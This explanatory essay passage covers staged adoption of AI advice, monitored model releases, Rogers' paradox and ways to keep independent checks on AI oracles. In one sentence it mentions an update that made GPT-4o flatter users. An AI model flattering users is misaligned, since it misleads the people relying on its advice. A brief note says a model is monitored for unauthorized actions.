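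A trial can also mislead if participation is compulsory. In an American experiment with preschool, 67% of the children assigned to the programme later finished high school, compared with 49% of the others. Manski points out that the first figure shows what would happen if preschool were compulsory, and the second what would happen if it were unavailable. If parents could choose, and nobody knew how they would choose or how each child would respond, the graduation rate could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. Similarly, if the ministry orders farmers in the ten districts to follow the schedule but later makes it optional for everyone else, the trial won't show what will happen when farmers can choose.

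### AI advice that people have tried in stages

A trial in Kenya has shown that it is practical to test AI advice in a controlled way. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in 16 clinics where clinical officers with three-year diplomas provide most of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use a language model that commented on their notes as they worked, and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, and the AI cost about four cents per patient.

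Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. So the AI may have helped a little or not at all. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the AI. The researchers caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms, since detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

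The AI monsoon forecasts that 38 million Indian farmers received in 2025 followed smaller projects too. The earlier trial in Telangana, which used no AI, covered about 250 villages, according to the University of Chicago. The research network J-PAL reports that the trial's forecast would have been right about 73% of the time over the previous fifty years. Weather forecasts then went to 9.45 million farmers by text message, as the non-profit Precision Development describes in *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. Of the farmers surveyed by phone, 90% said the information was useful for planting decisions.

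The stages tested different things. The village stage tested whether farmers would act on a good forecast, but not whether the later AI system would produce one. The phone surveys measured approval, as OpenAI did before releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Precision Development and its partners randomized part of the 2025 forecast rollout in the state of Odisha, which should allow a better comparison.

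### How AI companies release new models

AI companies also release products in stages, though usually much shorter ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It had concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A day later, the rollout had reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers, Notebookcheck reports. On 8 September, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud customers could use it too.

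Other releases in 2026 followed a similar pattern:

- In June, OpenAI planned to share GPT-5.6 with only a small group of partners at first, at the US government's request. Sam Altman reportedly told staff that officials would approve access one customer at a time, according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.
- Google limited Gemini 4 Carbon to a group of cybersecurity specialists for two weeks, then opened it to all paying developers and businesses, as UA.News' *Google opens access to Gemini 4 Carbon and unveils agent swarm feature* reports.
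- OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, to a few vetted customers. It planned to extend access over the following weeks, but only to others it had approved for advanced security work, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

These stages suit the danger they address, because security specialists get a head start on repairing flaws and some kinds of misuse show up quickly. OpenAI also keeps Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from most users, and it monitors the model for unauthorized actions and can stop them automatically. But the stages were not designed to test whether people who follow Astra's advice fare better than people who don't. The early users were selected organizations and paying customers, not a random sample, and five days is too short to reveal a bad harvest or a bad pension plan.

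People can adopt a model's advice gradually even if the model is released quickly. If all 100 districts get access to Astra in the same week, the ministry can try Astra's irrigation schedule in only ten of them. But nobody coordinates such a trial when individuals ask a chatbot about their diets. Millions of people may start following the same answer at once, without knowing they are taking part in an uncontrolled experiment.

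### Where staging fails

The new schedule can harm districts that have not adopted it. If the trial districts take more water from a shared river, districts downstream will get less and their crops will suffer. Since those downstream districts are the comparison sites, the new schedule will look better than it is. The ministry could assign whole river basins instead of single districts, but ten districts might lie in only three basins, and the trial would then be closer to three independent tests than ten.

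Other advice works only if everyone adopts it. The Balinese temple schedule, for example, would have shown little benefit in a trial on ten scattered fields. Ten adjacent districts might be enough to test an irrigation schedule, but a country can't test driving on the other side of the road in a tenth of its towns. Some advice has the reverse problem, which is easier to overlook, and stops working when everyone adopts it. Ten districts that switch to a profitable crop may prosper until the other 90 follow and the price collapses. This is one reason to extend advice in several steps and keep measuring the results at each.

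Rivals may also refuse to wait. Suppose a country that delays its new schedule loses export customers to a neighbour that doesn't, and for every district-year of delay this loss is four times the schedule's own benefit. Waiting then forgoes 5*B* instead of *B*. With harm still at ten times *B* and perfect detection, the chance of harm needed to justify staging rises from 9% to 33%. Both countries might then rush into a schedule with a 30% chance of harm, although they would do better if both waited. An agreement to wait could solve this, provided each country can check whether the other is keeping to it.

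AI companies face the same pressure. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping version 6.1 and days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI hurried. It had held back version 6.1 despite the same competition, and both companies have said that pacing development would make sense.

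Staging can limit irreversible harm but can't undo it. Suppose a bad schedule ruins the soil as soon as farmers adopt it, and the damage lasts for the rest of the 20 years. Adopting it everywhere would cause 2,000 district-years of harm, and a trial in ten districts would cause 200. If detection is perfect and the harm is ten times the benefit, staging is now better than immediate adoption if the chance of harm exceeds only 1.5%. But refusing the schedule is better than staging if that chance exceeds about 46%, compared with 85% when farmers could go back.

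If the oracle recommends releasing an insect or a microbe that spreads by itself, even a trial in one district may spread beyond it. A ministry could test the organism in a sealed laboratory or ask advisers who work independently of the oracle, but it can't try the release itself on a small scale.

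## Keeping people and systems that test independently

Staged adoption works only while some people are doing something else. In the irrigation example, the ministry could judge the new schedule because 90 districts kept the old one. But once an oracle's advice has succeeded a few times, each waiting district has good reason to follow it immediately and let others do the checking. If they all do this, nobody will notice when the advice stops working. Anthropologists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which people either find things out for themselves or copy others.

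### Rogers' paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps test the environment themselves, at some cost, and find out which behaviour suits it. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which costs them little or nothing. The argument then runs:

1. A tester does equally well whatever the others do, because its success depends only on what it finds out and what the testing costs.
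2. While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is a tester. They get recent information cheaply, do better than the testers and become more common.
3. As copiers become common, they mostly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If everybody copied, nobody would be watching the environment, and copiers would do worse than a tester.
4. Copying therefore spreads until copiers do only as well as testers. Testers do no better than before, so the average ends up where it would have been without any copying.

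The result seems paradoxical because cheap copying looks like a pure gain. Let *p* be the share of copiers and *u* the chance in each generation that a disturbance makes old knowledge no better than a guess. The chance that a copier's behaviour goes back to a test made *t* generations ago is *p*ᵗ⁻¹(1 − *p*), and the chance that no disturbance has happened since is (1 − *u*)ᵗ. If copying is free, adding up over every *t* gives a copier's average share of the full benefit:

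(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / [1 − *p*(1 − *u*)]

Suppose the right behaviour is worth 100 points, testing costs 50 and *u* is 5%.

| Share who test | Average for a tester | Average for a copier | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 50 | 95 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| 20% | 50 | 79 | 73 |
| 5.3% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 16 | 16 |

The population would do best, at about 75 points, if a little over a quarter of its members tested. But copiers would do much better than testers at that point, so copying keeps spreading until only one member in nineteen tests.

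Rogers thought human culture plainly helps people survive, so he reasoned that his model must leave out whatever makes it useful. He suggested four omissions. In the model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, learners don't favour useful behaviours, nobody improves what they have copied, and nobody judges the available information before deciding whether to copy. Real traditions have some of what the model lacks. Fijian women learn taboos partly from respected "wise women", and the students in the wheel experiment adjusted the arrangements they inherited. Someone who follows an oracle's answers exactly, with no way to judge or improve them, is closer to the snerdwumps in Rogers's model.

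### Adding an AI that learns from everybody

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 agents in a world where the right behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Agents with the right behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving the step, and the others 85%. An agent that learns by itself succeeds 62.7% of the time, after allowing for the model's penalty on individual learning. If every agent learns this way, the share with the right behaviour settles at 0.627 × 0.93, or about 0.58.

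The researchers then added an AI that anyone can consult without effort. After each step, it learns from the whole population, so its chance of being right equals the population's average. Over 200,000 steps, the share again settled at about 0.58. The result did not change when they made learning from other people harder or less reliable, so that the AI was more attractive by comparison. The AI only spreads what people have found out, and its convenience leads people to find out less.

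Collins and colleagues tried several remedies. One made the AI unavailable whenever an agent could expect to do better alone. This greatly reduced reliance on the AI but did not change the average.

It worked better to let agents consult the AI first and learn for themselves if its answer failed. If the AI is right 58% of the time and an agent's own learning succeeds 62.7% of the time, an agent who can use both has about an 84% chance of success. The AI then learns from a better-informed population, so its answers improve too. The gain was smaller when the world changed very quickly. This remedy assumes that people can tell when an answer has failed, as a programmer can when code crashes. A cook who has removed only the bitter taste from her cassava can't tell that it is still poisonous.

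The population did worse when the AI updated too rarely, especially in a fast-changing world, but beyond a certain rate further updates added little. An AI that could test the world easily and accurately improved the population's knowledge substantially, but one that tested often and drew wrong conclusions made it worse unless people checked its answers.

People may also lose the ability to check. In another version of the simulation, each consultation cut an agent's own learning ability by 10%, so ten consultations would leave it with about 35% of its original skill. The population then did worse than it had without this loss, even when agents could fall back on their own learning. It did well again when agents could also learn from one another, because they gradually turned from the AI to other agents. Learning from other agents carried a larger penalty but didn't reduce their skill. Phasing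 out the AI also let a population recover. The 10% loss is an assumption, so the simulation can't show how quickly real users lose their skills.

The simulated AI is much cruder than a real one because it copies the average person, whereas developers can give more weight to textbooks and trial results. Some real systems also run code, search for new evidence or learn from simulations. The model has only one AI and one right behaviour for everyone, while real people need different things in different places. Collins and colleagues offer the model as an aid to intuition. It shows that an accurate, popular adviser can reduce the testing that its accuracy depends on, but not how much this is happening.

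### Choosing among several AI systems

One response is to offer people more than one AI. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) simulates a population with three AIs. One learns from agents who tested the world in the previous step, another from agents who copied, and the third from all agents. When agents picked their sources at random, the share of agents with the right behaviour was 0.578, almost the same as before. When a central program told each agent how to learn and from whom, the share rose to 0.926.

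That program tracked how well every agent and every AI could be expected to perform. Agents could learn only from their five nearest neighbours on either side, and one AI was unavailable at any time, but the program could still find good sources. A ministry choosing among oracles rarely has such a record, least of all for advice whose harm takes decades to show. The gain also depends on some sources being right more often than others on at least some kinds of question.

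Bhatt and colleagues also tested how well people choose when to get help. Participants answered mathematics questions and could pay to hand a question over to a person or an AI. The AI got fewer elementary questions right than the average participant (62% against 80%) but more college ones (51% against 44%), so people needed to know when to use it. Unaided participants in a pilot study got about 60% right, while people who could choose a helper got 58%. Suggesting which helper to use raised this to 61%, and requiring people who got a question wrong to hand over the next one of the same kind raised it to 65%. The study had only 80 participants, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

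### When AI use makes people too similar

AI may narrow what people try, even if they keep working things out for themselves. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares people who use AI as a *complement*, getting suggestions from it but producing the work themselves, with people who use it as a *substitute*, letting it produce most of the work.

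Zhong and colleagues build on an earlier model by Henrich, in which everybody copies the most skilled person they can find. Most learners fall short, but a few surpass their teacher, and the next generation copies them. Progress therefore depends on how far learners typically fall short and how widely their results vary. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the typical shortfall and the variation, and that using it as a substitute reduces them more.

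In one of their examples, complement use cuts the typical shortfall by 20% and the variation by 5%, while substitute use halves both. The table applies these reductions to a group of 1,000, with made-up starting values of 5 points for the shortfall and 1 for the variation.

| Use of AI | Average learner's gap from the teacher | Rise in the group's best skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 points | 2.5 points |
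| Complement | 3.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Substitute | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |

Substitute users get closer to their teacher, so their neighbours have reason to imitate them. But their group produces fewer exceptional learners and improves more slowly. In the researchers' simulation, the group that adopted complement use was behind the substitute group at first but overtook it after 18 generations.

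When everyone could imitate everyone else, substitute use took over. Complement use could prevail only if people mostly imitated members of their own group, which gave its long-term advantage time to appear. It prevailed in one run with 85% of contacts within the group, but in a wider set of simulations it needed more than about 90%. The two used different settings, so neither figure is a reliable threshold.

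This is cultural group selection applied to AI use. As a safeguard, it has the same weakness, because the benefit takes generations to arrive and an app can reach every group in a day. Zhong and colleagues admit that Henrich's model lacks strong empirical support. They also note that people who use AI may go through more rounds of learning, and so reach a high level before progress stalls. They recommend preserving boundaries between organizations and training different models on different data.

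### Groups that are only partly connected

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested the value of such boundaries with real people. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, the participants were 144 students in groups of six. Each student had 72 tries at mixing a virtual remedy from three ingredients. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two paths, A and B. To get beyond the third discovery on either path, a group had to combine the third discoveries from both.

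In fully connected groups, after every try, students saw what all five others had made. The other groups were split into three pairs, and students saw only their partner's mixtures, but in the second half of the experiment some visited other pairs.

| Third discovery made | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| On path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| On path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| On both paths | 0% | 58.3% |

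The fully connected groups did better at first, but their members quickly copied whoever was ahead and so stayed on one path. On average, they found their best remedy after only 35 tries. Separation did not always help, since in three of the partly connected groups all the pairs happened to take the same path.

In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, better-connected groups did better, even on a problem with several tempting but inferior solutions. Derex and Boyd point out that players in that experiment could jump to any solution at any time, whereas most technology builds on earlier discoveries. They also warn that copying was effortless in their own experiment. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups may lose skills. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) later presented a model in which culture accumulates most at intermediate levels of separation.

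Philosophers of science have had a similar debate. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that a simulated community of scientists can be more reliable, but slower to settle a question, when its members know less about one another's results. Suppose one of two treatments is slightly better but does badly in its first few trials. If every doctor hears about those trials, they may all drop the treatment and never discover their mistake. Doctors who haven't heard will keep using it and collect better evidence.

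*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that this benefit doesn't hold across all the model's settings. In his review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) agrees that variety matters only for hard problems, such as choosing between options whose results are close or highly variable. He adds that some ways of preserving variety can split a community into hostile camps.

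Judging advice whose harms are slow or rare is a hard problem in this sense, so there is a case for keeping some communities from copying one another too quickly. But a village that doesn't hear about a poisoning in a neighbouring village can't use that knowledge to avoid the same harm. It is probably best to report harms everywhere immediately, while letting communities copy apparent successes more slowly.

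### Why rival AI systems are not independent

Zollman's example shows that agreement can be weak evidence. Several people each draw three marbles from a bag in private, then announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The first person draws mostly red and says red. You are fourth, and you have drawn two blue and one red. The three people before you all said red, so you say red too. But the second person may have been swayed by the first, and the third would have said red whatever they drew. The group can settle on the wrong colour even though everyone has reasoned sensibly.

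AI systems trained on similar text are like people who have drawn some of the same marbles. If a mistake about soil salt appears in most farming manuals, two companies' models can both learn it even if the companies have no contact. Developers also train some models on other models' output, which can pass mistakes on directly. The studies of correlated errors found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

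Similar reading has similar effects on people. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes research on "twin" discoveries, which separate scientists make at almost the same time. The overlap between the scientists' work in the published literature partly predicts these discoveries. When two such scientists agree, they may both be right, but they agree partly because they have read the same work.

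The overlap between models may grow as AI writes more of the written record. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) explains that when developers retrain models on earlier models' output, the rarest material disappears first. For irrigation, that material might be the account of what one district did in the worst drought of the century.

A second adviser is useful if it would not fail for the same reason as the first. A crop simulation based on soil physics and this year's river measurements may be a better check on a chatbot than another chatbot is. But someone should still find out whether the simulation's builders relied on the manuals that contain the mistake about salt.

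### Three ways to keep independent checks

**Communities that don't adopt.** The ministry could keep ten of its 100 districts on the old irrigation schedule indefinitely, for comparison with the new one. If the new schedule is good, the country forgoes a tenth of its possible benefit every year. The other districts could compensate these ten, since everyone gains from the comparison. The ten need enough farmers and engineers to keep the old skills alive, and they should be free to abandon the old schedule if it stops working for them.

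The ten districts can lose their independence while still officially on the old schedule. Farmers there may ask the oracle on their phones, or buy seed that suits the new schedule because shops stock nothing else. The ministry therefore has to check what farmers actually do. If planting dates in these districts drift towards those elsewhere, the comparison is losing its value.

Building a second oracle with its own data and methods is expensive. It will probably be worse than the leading one on most questions, so customers have little reason to pay for it. A government or a group of users may have to fund it instead.

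Suppose the leading oracle is wrong 3% of the time and the second 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 15 questions in 10,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, as three leading models' did in one study, both will be wrong on about 220. Counting shared errors on questions with known answers is a good test of independence, and it is worth repeating after every update. But the test questions need to resemble the ones that matter, because two systems may differ on arithmetic and still share a mistake about salt.

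One way to keep testers is to pay them. In the snerdwump example, suppose 20% of the population test and the rest copy. If each copier paid about 6 points and each tester received about 23, everyone would end up with 73 points instead of 50. The market won't produce these payments on its own, because people who don't pay can still copy the results.

A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a model in which AI replaces the help to the patient but not the addition to common knowledge. In that model, common knowledge collapses only if people sharply reduce their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties can keep them making that effort. An experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker, which Zollman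 reviews, offers some encouraging evidence. Participants paid for their own information more often than was worthwhile for them, which can help everyone who comes after.

Paid testers also have an incentive to save effort by asking the oracle what they ought to find, so they should have to submit their raw measurements. The ministry can also plant faults, for instance by slipping a schedule it knows is bad into a batch for a small test field and seeing whether the testers object. If they catch nine faults in ten and never raise a false alarm, a clean report raises the odds that a schedule is sound by a factor of ten. If they catch only three in ten, the factor is about 1.4.
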